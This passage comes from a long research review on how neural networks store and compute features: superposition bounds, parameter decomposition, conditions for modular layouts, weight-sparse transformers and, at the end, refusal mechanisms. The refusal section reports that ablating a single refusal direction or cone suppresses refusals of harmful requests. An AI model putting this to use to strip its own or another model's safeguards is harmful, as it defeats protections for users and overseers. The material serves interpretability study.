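| Neurons | √(m′ log m′) ≈ 4,500 | √m′ · log m′ ≈ 20,000 |
| Parameters | m′ log m′ ≈ 20 million | m′ (log m′)² ≈ 400 million |

One neuron per output would take a million neurons, so superposition reduces the number about fiftyfold. Computing a million features still takes far more neurons than storing them takes dimensions. A layer can store them in a number of dimensions proportional to log m′, and log m′ is about 20 here.

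These bounds are consistent with the much smaller network of Hänni and colleagues, whose task is a single fixed function and who do not count the weights that read out each pair. Adler and Shavit require the network to compress the results again for the next layer. Both papers assume that features are on or off and that few are on at once. In Adler and Shavit's construction, the number of neurons grows exponentially with the number of active features. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether most features in real networks are rare.

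The saving also applies only to neurons. The network with a million separate neurons needs two nonzero weights and a bias for each, or three million parameters in all, compared with 400 million in Adler and Shavit's construction. However, an ordinary layer stores a weight for every possible connection, so each extra neuron adds many weights even if most of them are zero. Whether the smallest network keeps its parts separate therefore depends on whether size is measured in neurons or nonzero weights.

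A newer paper, *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), gives exact constants for the related question of how wide a vector must be for the next layer to read every pairwise AND from it. For random directions with ten of a million features active, its leading formulas give between about 1,400 and 2,600 dimensions, depending on how one sets the thresholds and defines success. Requiring every output to be correct with high probability takes fewer dimensions than requiring the expected number of errors to approach zero, because errors come in clusters. If interference distorts the reading of one feature, it can spoil many of the pairs that include it, so a rare bad input adds a lot to the expected number of errors. These widths exclude the readout units, one for each of the 500 billion pairs.

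### A dense circuit for a simple function

The constructions show that such networks can exist, but training may not find them. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks to compute the AND of every pair of 100 features, usually with three features on at a time and 1,000 hidden neurons for the 4,950 pairs. Every neuron took input from every feature, with a weight of roughly 0.1 or −0.25, instead of having the sparse random connections used in the theory.

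For any pair of features, this divides the neurons into four classes. With a bias of 0.05, and ignoring the other features, their activations are:

| Features on | A: both weights positive | B: only the first positive | C: only the second positive | D: both negative | 4(A + D − B − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
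| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the AND. Other active features add noise to each neuron, but most of it averages out because each class contains many neurons. Changing the weights on the four classes can produce any other function of the two features.

AND is about as simple as a constituent function can be, and one neuron can compute it, but here each AND depends on every neuron in the layer. The networks used this layout even when they had 4,950 neurons, enough for one per pair, so a shortage of neurons can't be the whole explanation. Even with spare neurons, the dense layout reduces noise by averaging over more of them. Weight decay may also have encouraged this layout, since it penalizes squared weights and so favors many small weights over a few large ones. The networks also had plenty of readout weights, so they could easily combine all the neurons for each output.

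Other networks learn something closer to the sparse design. Adler and Shavit report that later work with Dan Alistarh found output codes like theirs in small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. So superposition alone does not determine whether a function will use about 20 neurons, as in a code, or all of them.

The five-step forecast should therefore predict that if a layer computes many rarely used functions, a search for the neurons behind one of them may find a diffuse mechanism, or a small set of neurons that also do other work. But each function could still have a compact description in different units, such as a direction in activation space or a component of the weights.

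### Taking weights apart

A direction shows what a layer represents, but not how the network computed it. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for mechanisms in the weights. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits a trained network's weights into components that should add up to the original weights. The network should need as few components as possible on any one input, and each component should be as simple as possible.

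In the three-feature example, the storage weights form a matrix whose columns are v₁, v₂ and v₃. The right decomposition has three components, each containing one column and zeros elsewhere. If only feature 2 is active, deleting the other two components does not change the output. The component for feature 2 uses both neurons but stores only that feature.

The first method was expensive, because each component was as large as the whole network, and it worked only for a narrow range of settings. Stochastic parameter decomposition, the successor by Bushnaq and colleagues, uses smaller components of the form

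W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Here each component measures how far the incoming activation extends along its vector v and adds that multiple of another vector, u, to the output. A small helper network estimates how necessary each component is on each input, from g = 0 (not needed) to g = 1 (fully needed). The method multiplies every component by a random number between its g and 1 and trains the components to keep the output the same. A penalty keeps g low, so a component counts as necessary only if weakening it would change the output.

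One test network had 50 neurons and 100 inputs, and had to compute x + max(0, x) for each input. It didn't have enough neurons to give each of the 100 functions its own, and if it had given 50 of them a neuron each, it would have done poorly on the other 50. Stochastic decomposition found 100 separate components in the weights leading into the neurons, one for each function. Each component used several neurons, which it shared with other components.

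### From toy networks to a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter version of the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Random deletions rarely include the most damaging combination, so the new method also searches for the deletions of supposedly unneeded components that do the most damage, and trains the components to withstand those too. It produced about 10,000 components in use, of which the model needed an average of 205 (2.1%) at each position in a text.

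Many components had recognizable roles. In the second layer, one responded to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and another to the word "it". No query or key component in that layer was confined to a single attention head. For example, several heads attend to recent tokens, and a researcher examining heads would probably study the one that does so most strongly. The decomposition instead yielded one query component and one key component that together produced this behavior across heads. Ablating that query component greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating other query components had little effect.

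The revised forecast predicts this pattern, but the decomposition is far from exact. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the components marked as necessary, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. They also searched for harmful deletions. The divergence between the altered and original predictions, where 0 means identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of components that the method marks as unimportant can therefore change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that some of these failures are acceptable, since an adversary can combine tiny amounts of interference that would never add up in normal use, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

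Bushnaq and colleagues also tried editing the model through one component, so that it would complete emoticons with the letter "o". The edit worked, but a conventional fine-tuning method using 947 examples had the same effect and disturbed other predictions less. They had chosen the task because a few components seemed to be devoted to it, so the result is weak evidence about how easy other behaviors would be to edit.

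Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) took a different approach to larger models in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. They approximate a weight matrix as a product AB, where most entries of A and B are zero. Each intermediate unit then connects to only a few inputs and outputs. They tested the method on models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, usually replacing one matrix at a time. At the same accuracy, it needed less than 1% of the data that other methods needed and found circuits with fewer connections on tasks such as indirect object identification. Exact factorizations without zeros did not give the same advantage, so the advantage came from the sparse connections and not just from rewriting the matrix as a product.

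### Structure in the model or in the tool

There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum of components, and these methods favor sparse ones. The sparsity of the components may therefore reflect the method rather than how the model works. Yan and colleagues fix the number of nonzero entries in advance, so the sparsity of their result is no evidence about the original model. It is still informative that the model works afterward and that small circuits in the new units carry out a task.

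Bushnaq and colleagues give an extreme example of a misleading decomposition. One could invent a separate component for every training input, chosen to reproduce the model's output on that input alone, and add a last component to make the total match the original weights. Each input would need only one component, and the reconstruction would be perfect, but the components would form a lookup table unrelated to the model's computation. Requiring the output to stay the same whichever unneeded components are deleted rules this out, because the remaining components for other inputs would interfere. The failures under adversarial deletion therefore weaken the main safeguard against an artificial decomposition.

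The toy networks provide evidence on both sides. Stochastic decomposition recovered the directions of the correct components almost perfectly in Elhage and colleagues' model, where those components are known. In the network with 100 functions, the earlier method divided the weights leading out of the neurons into about 100 components, while stochastic decomposition found a single large block. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the earlier result to a badly chosen setting. But their own method also divided the block into roughly one piece per function when they set the penalty on necessary components too high. It would have been hard to tell which setting was right without knowing the answer in advance.

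When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of components available in the language model eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. They compared this with transcoders, which replace an MLP with a wider layer of rarely active units. The number of transcoder units in use rose almost in proportion to the number available, partly because single features split into narrower ones. The stable component count suggests that the model's weights limit how finely the method can divide them.

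The components themselves were less stable. Across runs that differed only in random seed, components had an average similarity of 0.28 to their closest match in another run, where 1 means identical and untrained components score 0.01. Transcoders with their usual training objective scored 0.61 to 0.81 on a similar measure. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a single correct decomposition exists and suggest that many sets of components may be equally faithful. Searches for circuits can similarly return several with little overlap for the same task.

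A combination of features can also be readable from a network that was never trained to compute it. Hänni and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer with random weights, a suitable weighted sum of the activations recovers the AND of any pair of features. A researcher could therefore find an accurate direction for "weapon and instructions" in a network that has never learned to use that combination. The researcher would also have to show, for example by ablation, that the model's behavior depends on that direction.

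The forecast could be tested without settling which decomposition is correct. Researchers could fix the method and the permitted error, decompose the same model from several seeds, and count the components each of two behaviors needs. If one behavior needed ten times as many as the other in every run, the difference would probably reflect the model, even if the components themselves differed between runs. Repeating the comparison with a second method would help rule out a bias in the first. Decomposing a network with random weights would show how much sparsity the method produces on its own.

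## When a modular layout is the cheapest one

Overlapping features save neurons when neurons are scarce and most features are inactive. If a network has neurons to spare but is penalized for their activity, the layout with the lowest penalty can give each variable its own neurons. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu et al., 2024) derives the exact conditions for this in a simple model. They depend on which combinations of values occur in the data.

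### Which combinations the data contain

The model is a linear autoencoder, a network that encodes a list of variables s as activations z and then recovers the variables from the activations, using only weighted sums and constants:

z = W_in s + b_in,  s = W_out z + b_out,  z ≥ 0

The recovery must be exact, no activation may be negative, and there must be more neurons than variables. Among the networks that meet these requirements, the best one minimizes

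(average of ‖z‖²) + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²)

The first term is the energy that the activations use, and the second penalizes large weights. The requirements are based on brain cells, which cannot fire at a negative rate and need energy to fire. Their closest counterparts in machine learning are the ReLU and weight decay. The layout is modular if each neuron depends on at most one variable.

Take two uncorrelated variables, s₁ and s₂, that each average zero and range from −1 to 1. A neuron that carries s₁ with a weight of 1 has the activation s₁ + b, and the bias b must be at least 1 to keep it from going negative. Its average energy is the variance of s₁ plus b². A mixed neuron has the activation s₁ + s₂ + b, and its average energy is the sum of the two variances plus b². The variances are the same in both layouts, so only the squared biases matter:

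| Layout | Lowest value before the bias | Energy due to the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate neurons | −1 and −1 | 1² + 1² = 2 |
| One mixed neuron, if both minima can occur together | −2 | 2² = 4 |
| One mixed neuron, if the lowest joint sum is −1.2 | −1.2 | 1.2² = 1.44 |

A single mixed neuron cannot recover both variables, so the network needs other neurons too. Mixing saves energy if s₁ and s₂ are never very low at the same time, meaning that the lowest value of s₁ + s₂ is above −√2, or about −1.41. Near that threshold, one example can change which layout is best. Dorrell and colleagues constructed two data sets that differed in a single data point, and the best network was modular for one and mixed for the other.

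For any number of variables, let s̄ be the variables after subtracting their averages, with signs chosen so that no variable's minimum is further from zero than its maximum. The best layout is modular if, for every set of weights w that combines two or more variables,

(min w·s̄)² + Σ w_j w_k ⟨s̄_j s̄_k⟩ > Σ (w_j · min s̄_j)²

where the first sum runs over all pairs with j ≠ k and the angle brackets denote an average over the data. The left side is the cost of a mixed neuron, including a term for correlations, and the right side is the cost of separate ones. If even one set of weights violates the inequality, some mixing saves energy.

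In the two-variable example, the condition is met, and separate neurons are best, if a rubber band stretched around the plotted data points would enclose the circle of radius 1 around the origin. The band around a full square of data encloses this circle, but removing the corner where s₁ + s₂ is below −1.2 leaves part of the circle outside the band. When the variables are correlated, the circle becomes an ellipse.

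If every pair of extreme values occurs together somewhere in the data, the best layout is modular no matter how strongly the variables are correlated. Dorrell and colleagues call such variables range independent. Earlier work had proved modularity only for statistically independent variables, a much stronger requirement. In many simulations, the inequalities predicted which data sets would lead to mixing, whereas a standard measure of statistical dependence did not.

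### Tests in nonlinear networks

The proof covers only linear networks, but the same pattern appeared in nonlinear ones. In one experiment, a ReLU network received an image with a single bright pixel and was trained to identify which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it had within that region. The hidden neurons specialized in one variable or the other only when the training penalized activity and weights. When the researchers removed the extreme combinations of region and position (the corners) from the data, individual neurons responded to both variables. Removing the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal, did not have this effect. Correlations that kept the corners reduced specialization less than removing the corners did, even when the two variables were equally dependent by a statistical measure.

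In another experiment, recurrent networks moved through simulated rooms and reported their own position and their displacement from a reward. The reward was in a random place in some rooms and in one of two fixed places in others. Separate neurons encoded position and reward as long as some of the rooms had randomly placed rewards. When the reward was in a fixed place in every room, the same neurons encoded both.

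The work also suggests how researchers could mistake a modular layout for a mixed one. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated but range independent, and each neuron encoded one object. When they analyzed the neurons using only two of the objects, the neurons for the third appeared to respond to a mixture of those two. A neuron in a language model could look mixed for the same reason, if researchers leave the variable it encodes out of their analysis.

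The theory is limited by its requirement that recovery be exact, which makes a combination that occurs once in a million examples count as much as a common one. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed small errors, the best network ignored very rare combinations. The main theorem also treats each variable as a single number, although they extended part of the result to variables with several dimensions and to other measures of activity.

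This theory concerns efficient representation, not approximation rates. An autoencoder copies its variables without combining them, so there is no computation graph, and the question of how many units a given accuracy requires doesn't arise. The theory still matters for the fourth step of the five-step forecast, because two networks can perform the same function on different data and have opposite layouts.

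### Goals that change

Biologists faced the question of modularity earlier, because organisms are modular but the solutions produced by simulated evolution usually aren't. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) report in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* that non-modular solutions far outnumber modular ones and usually score higher. Even a population that starts with a modular design soon loses it, because there is nearly always some connection between the modules that would raise the score.

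In 2005, Kashtan and Alon proposed that changing goals could explain the difference. In one experiment, they evolved circuits out of NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1. When the goal was always (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z), evolution typically produced a compact, tangled circuit, with 10 gates in the published example. In other runs, the goal switched every 20 generations between that one and (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z). The resulting circuit had 11 gates, with a module for each XOR and a third module that could change from AND to OR with a few rewired connections.

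The tangled circuit used fewer gates than the modular one, contrary to the assumption in the five-step forecast. The modular circuit's advantage was that it had to change very little when the goal switched. Kashtan and Alon suggest that the switching guides a population toward networks that are close to good solutions for each goal.

Kashtan and colleagues later reduced the idea to an example solvable by hand. The "network" is a two-by-two matrix, with a penalty proportional to the sum of its squared entries. The first goal is to map the input (1, 1) to itself, and the second is to map (1, −1) to itself.

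| Matrix | Meets first goal | Meets second goal | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | yes | yes | 2 |
| Rows (½, ½) and (½, ½) | yes | no | 1 |
| Rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½) | no | yes | 1 |

For either goal alone, the matrix with the lowest penalty is mixed. The modular matrix in the first row is the only one that meets both goals, and evolution approaches it when the goals alternate. Evolution gets there faster than it gets to the best matrix for a single goal, because a fixed goal has many nearly equivalent solutions that differ only in the small penalty term.

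The modular matrix is also the best one if the goals don't alternate and each network's score is its average over the two, which amounts to training on two examples instead of one. The first example alone does not determine which input an output should follow, because its two inputs are equal. As in the autoencoder, mixing inputs carries little penalty when some combinations are missing. Language models train on a broad mixture of text, so the averaged version is the closer comparison to them.

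Some other simulations have not found the effect. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) alternated the targets of simulated gene networks, and modularity did not increase for any combination of settings, or in a variant where only half of the target mattered for the competition. Kashtan and colleagues note that random goals without shared subgoals also usually fail to produce modules.

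### The search for a selection theorem

A selection theorem would state which properties a process such as evolution or training tends to produce in the systems it shapes. In 2022, a project that began at the AI Safety Camp, a research program, looked for a selection theorem about modularity. According to Callum McDougall's *Selection Theorems* (2022), the project's members asked how to measure modularity and which factors select for it. One member was Lucius Bushnaq, who later worked on splitting networks' weights into components. The members hoped that people could more easily modify and control an AI system's goals if those goals formed a submodule.

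The team mostly failed to reproduce the 2005 neural-network experiment, in which networks had to recognize patterns on the left and right halves of a small image. Their networks were not modular whether the goal was fixed or changing, and varying the mutation rate and population size made no difference. They had simplified how the program chose parents for the next generation, but they argued that a general effect should still appear despite such a change.

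They suggested that this may be because repeated switching between the same two goals favors a tangled network that happens to need very few changes for that switch. Modules would then be more useful for goals that are new to the network. To test this, they proposed drawing each new goal from a large set of goals that share subgoals and never using the same goal twice.

Even defining a modular change of goal was hard. The team's definition required that some good network for the old goal differ from some good network for the new goal only within a single submodule. A reader pointed out that many networks need only a tenth of their parameters. All the changes could go into that tenth, so nearly any two goals would meet the definition. Like compositional sparsity, it was too broad to distinguish one case from another.

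### Costly connections

Changing goals may not be necessary if connections are expensive. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved small networks that looked at eight pixels and had to decide whether there was a target pattern on both the left and the right. In half of the experiments, selection rewarded only correct answers. In the other half, it also favored short connections, though more weakly. They ran 50 trials of each kind for 25,000 generations:

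| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median graph modularity Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |

Clune and colleagues then took networks that answered perfectly and changed the goal from "both sides" to "either side". Networks that had evolved with a penalty on connection length needed a median of 3 generations to adapt, compared with 65 for the others. Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length also increased modularity.

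A systematic search found perfect networks across the whole range from modular to tangled, which explains why evolving for performance alone did not lead to modules. The perfect networks with the fewest connections, however, were highly modular. The fourth step of the forecast therefore held here, where the resource was connections, although it failed for the circuits of NAND gates.

The connection cost also raised Q on a task with no natural parts, deciding whether any four pixels were on. Q rose less than on the task with two sides, but the result shows that a connection cost can produce clusters in a network's wiring that don't match any division in the task.

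The way a search changes a network also affects whether the network becomes modular. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2013) found that a common mutation rule, which adds random numbers to connection strengths, leads to modularity only in special situations. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (2018) found that sparse connections and random disturbances to a network's starting state mainly amplify the modularity that other pressures produce.

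### Noise and weight decay

Evolution is a poor model of gradient descent, so it helps to know which of these pressures have an equivalent in ordinary training. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained networks with three hidden layers to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input, so a modular network would have four separate channels. They added noise to each neuron with variance proportional to |h|^α, where h is the neuron's activation.

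When α was 0, so that all neurons were equally noisy, the networks mixed the four inputs and separated them again later. When α was 1 or 2, so that more active neurons were noisier, four distinct channels appeared. The mathematics for a network with one hidden layer suggests why. On average, the noise adds

σ² Σ W_ij² |h_j|^α

to the squared error, where W_ij is the weight from hidden neuron j to output i and σ sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0, the activations drop out, and what remains is the sum of the squared weights, which is the penalty that weight decay applies. That sum stays the same if one rotates the hidden layer's activations and adjusts the weights to match, so mixing several inputs in one neuron costs nothing extra. With a larger α, the penalty depends on individual neurons' activity, and a network can lower it by separating the channels.

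Qian and colleagues obtained the same effect without noise by adding a penalty of this form to the training objective. It did not make a linear network modular, and stronger noise produced clearer modules but larger errors. The number of training examples needed also grew exponentially with the number of separate functions. Such a penalty could therefore help little with a behavior that has many parts unless there is a great deal of training data.

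Weight decay has some influence on the layout. In the proof by Dorrell and colleagues, the weights are smallest when the variables have perpendicular directions in activation space. Giving each variable its own neurons achieves this, but any rotation of that layout keeps the weights just as small. Weight decay may therefore encourage separate directions in a network that has enough room for them, but aligning those directions with neurons requires a penalty on individual neurons' activity.

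### A sparsity penalty during training

Penalizing the absolute values of a network's weights drives many of them to zero or very close to it, while penalizing their squares mostly makes them smaller. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) tested both penalties in networks with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units. Each network took two seven-bit inputs, a and b, and had to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at once.

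Shi and colleagues estimated how much removing each weight would change each of the five results. They computed a modularity score for each layer, which is high if the important weights each matter for one rule and low if they matter for several. Without a penalty, the median scores over 30 training runs were 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277 from the first layer to the last. With a penalty of strength 5 on absolute values, the deepest layer's score rose to 0.883, and doubling the penalty did not raise it further. The first layer remained comparatively unspecialized, probably because all five rules need the same information about the inputs.

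Each rule had its own outputs, but this alone doesn't explain the specialization near them, because the networks without a penalty had the same outputs and a low score. The squared penalty also produced less specialization in the deeper layers than the absolute penalty, and it left larger sets of weights for each rule.

When the researchers kept only the weights they had selected for one rule, the network stayed largely accurate on that rule but became less accurate on the others. They also computed a(a + b) without the weights selected for it, by feeding the inputs through the addition weights and then feeding the result and a through the multiplication weights. At the two strongest penalties they tested, this worked at least as well as the full network. A second arrangement, which computed a² and ab separately and added them, also succeeded, so the trained parts were compatible with two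 different computation graphs for the same function.

All five tasks were present throughout this training. In Michaud and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, training on only one skill with a group-sparsity penalty erased the other. A sparsity penalty appears to separate only skills that are still needed for the training data. Shi and colleagues also specified the rules and their outputs in advance, and they note that tasks without such clear boundaries might not separate in the same way.

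### Pruning after training

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether deleting weights from a finished model gives the same benefit. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a vision transformer, which classifies images, and retrained it to recover accuracy. As a control, Zhang retrained another copy without removing any weights.

The weights did become more modular as more of them were removed. Zhang measured how much more cleanly they split into groups than copies with the same weights in random positions. The difference rose from 0.27 in the original model to 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed and 1.03 with 90% removed.

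Pruning did not simplify the model's decisions. For each of 100 kinds of object, Zhang looked for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could reproduce the model's decision about whether an image showed that kind of object. The circuits used an average of 15% of the 74,160 nodes in the original model, and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more in models pruned by the main method. Circuits for different objects also overlapped as much as before. They contained fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model.

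The contrast with Shi and colleagues suggests that a network's functions separate only if it trains under the penalty. But the two experiments also differ in model, task and measure, and no experiment here isolates the effect of when the penalty is applied.

### Transformers with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made the largest attempt to build sparsity into training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which made it difficult to spread a concept over many neurons.

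The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when all activations outside it were fixed at their average values. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting code. Removing a circuit from the intact model severely harmed performance on the circuit's task.

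Some of the circuits were small enough to describe completely. The one for closing strings had nine connections. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark, and another recorded whether it was single or double. An attention head later in the network used the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copied the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

Another circuit determined whether to close one list or two nested ones. It averaged a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and checked whether the average was high enough. A very long list should therefore dilute the average and cause the model to treat a nested list as a single one. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit was inspectable in the strict sense because the researchers could predict a failure on new inputs by reading it.

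At a fixed total size, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but made worse predictions. Increasing total size improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not yet keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to compete with the leading models. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

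Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the comparison on three tasks with simple English stories. Drori counted nodes instead of connections, because any given set of nodes has fewer connections in a sparse model, so counting connections could exaggerate the sparse models' advantage. On two tasks, the sparse models still had smaller circuits. On the third, two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

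Drori also found that the search could return circuits that misdescribe the model. In one test, "is" had to follow a sentence about a man and "when" had to follow one about a woman. This task is meaningless, but the search found about 30 nodes that performed it with over 95% accuracy. In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. The search used only prompts in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Many circuits did this and failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right on 81% of those prompts. Drori concludes that the search method is flawed, but draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is worthwhile.

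### Reading one weight at a time

One way to avoid this problem is not to search for circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a person could describe when a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*", for recognizing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. If the rule was right, this recovered most of the weight's effect, while restoring the weight everywhere else recovered little.

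A rule passed their strictest test only if it reliably worked on ten new samples of text:

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

Drori's two models have the same architecture and training data, so the difference between them is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models had a reliable rule. The method may miss rules for other weights, since it considers only rules about nearby words and not, for example, whether a sentence is about a person.

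However, even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights had no reliable description. The rules also identify when a weight matters but not what it contributes. One neuron in the model by Gao and colleagues was active mainly on numbers, but some of its nine input weights responded to single digits and others to two- or three-digit numbers. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim would need a further step to explain how such weights work together to produce a behavior.

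To apply sparse models to existing systems, Gao and colleagues trained some of them alongside an ordinary model, with linear "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in one sparse model and translated the change through the bridges, the ordinary model closed strings with the other mark. They propose training sparse models this way on narrow but important kinds of text, including examples of refusal, deception and goal-seeking. In a comment on Leo Gao's 2025 announcement of the work, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the approach would extend to the goals and principles behind important decisions, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons and attention channels.

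### Predicting the layout of a language model

To predict whether a network will keep its parts separate, researchers need to know the function it computes, which combinations of values its training data contain, and what its training penalizes. Even if the function has clear parts, neurons can mix them when the data lack some extreme combinations. A penalty on connections can also produce clusters even when the task has no parts.

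Ordinary language models are commonly trained with weight decay, and usually without a penalty for each connection or for neurons' activity. The evidence from Dorrell and colleagues and Qian and colleagues suggests that researchers will find separate directions in these models more often than separate neurons. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits traced through language models' MLP neurons are as sparse as those traced through the features of sparse autoencoders. Individual neurons may therefore be more useful than the weight decay argument suggests.

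The role of the data is easier to test. Suppose a refusal policy depends on how dangerous a topic is and how much detail the user wants. Researchers could train two sets of small models on this policy with the same penalties on activity and weights. The training data for the first set would include every combination of danger and detail, while the data for the second would leave out requests for a great deal of detail about very dangerous topics. If the task alone determined the layout, both sets should separate danger and detail to the same degree. The range theory predicts more mixing in the second set if the excluded range of combinations is large enough.

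If the prediction held, developers might be able to make a mechanism more modular by adding the missing kinds of prompts to the training data. That would take much less computation than training a sparse model, which requires hundreds of times as much as training an ordinary one. But the experiments on range used small networks with penalties on activity, and adding prompts might have little effect on a large language model without such a penalty.

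## Refusal: what the theory would predict and what has been found

Every behavior is composed of simple parts, so predicting whether models will implement refusal modularly requires a more specific property of refusal. Models can refuse for many reasons and in many ways, but every refusal results from the same choice not to do what the user asked.

### A forecast from the function

A model may refuse requests that are dangerous, invade someone's privacy, leave out essential information or call for an ability it lacks. The refusal may include an apology, a reference to the law or a request for clarification, in any language the model can write.

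Suppose a reply has 20 features, such as whether it opens with an apology, and each depends on the same three judgments about the request. If the model computes each feature separately, it needs 20 functions of three inputs. Ignoring constants, the rate proved by Poggio and colleagues gives 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 units for r = 1 and ε = 0.1. If the model instead uses the three judgments to compute a decision and the main reason for it, and each feature depends only on these two, it needs two functions of three inputs and 20 functions of two inputs, or 2,000 + 2,000 = 4,000 units.

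This count favors a narrow decision. The judgments that feed it should be more varied, because recognizing malware takes different knowledge from recognizing fraud. The forecast therefore has four parts:

1. Different kinds of refusal share one decision, which the model represents along one direction or a few.
2. The judgments feeding the decision take up more directions and differ between kinds of request.
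3. The judgments are separate from the decision, so changing the decision leaves them intact.
4. The reason for refusing reaches the reply separately from the decision.

This forecast was made after the experiments it is supposed to explain. Someone who knew of different results could have divided refusal into different parts, so the forecast's agreement with the experiments is much weaker evidence than a successful advance prediction. The forecast also assumes that training finds the more efficient layout. Csordás and colleagues' networks learned two adders where one would have been enough, so a model could also learn several separate decisions to refuse.

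### One direction or several

In 2024, interpretability researchers reported that refusal depended on a single direction in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They estimated the direction from the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing it reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. The first part of the forecast fits this result closely because the result was already well known when the forecast was written.

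Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimization to look for other directions with the same effects and found whole cones of them. A cone is the set of all sums of non-negative multiples of a few perpendicular directions. Every direction in these cones controlled refusal. All the models they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although the control became less reliable as dimensions were added. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions. Even five dimensions are few compared with the full activation space, which has 1,536 dimensions in the smallest of these models and 5,120 in the largest.

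Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers combine them. Removing one direction often weakened another in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions that stayed just as strong when the others were removed, and found several in each model. Removing several of these from Gemma 2 2B had a greater effect than removing one. They conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

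The results also fit a single decision with several inputs. Suppose a model refuses when a + b is above 1.5, where a and b are two judgments stored along perpendicular directions. If both equal 1, removing either prevents the refusal, and raising either makes it more likely. Removing a does not change b. The two directions then pass the test of independence and span a two-dimensional cone, although the model makes only one decision. To distinguish this from two separate decisions, researchers would have to trace what later layers do with each direction. Wollschläger and colleagues also note that they optimized all their directions toward the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

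### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

If the decision to refuse is separate from the judgments, a model could recognize a request as harmful and still answer it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found such cases in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Chat software adds a few tokens after the user's instruction to mark where the reply begins. At the last token of the instruction, the models' activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the last added token, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. When a model answered a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the first position, but those for requests it accepted at the second.

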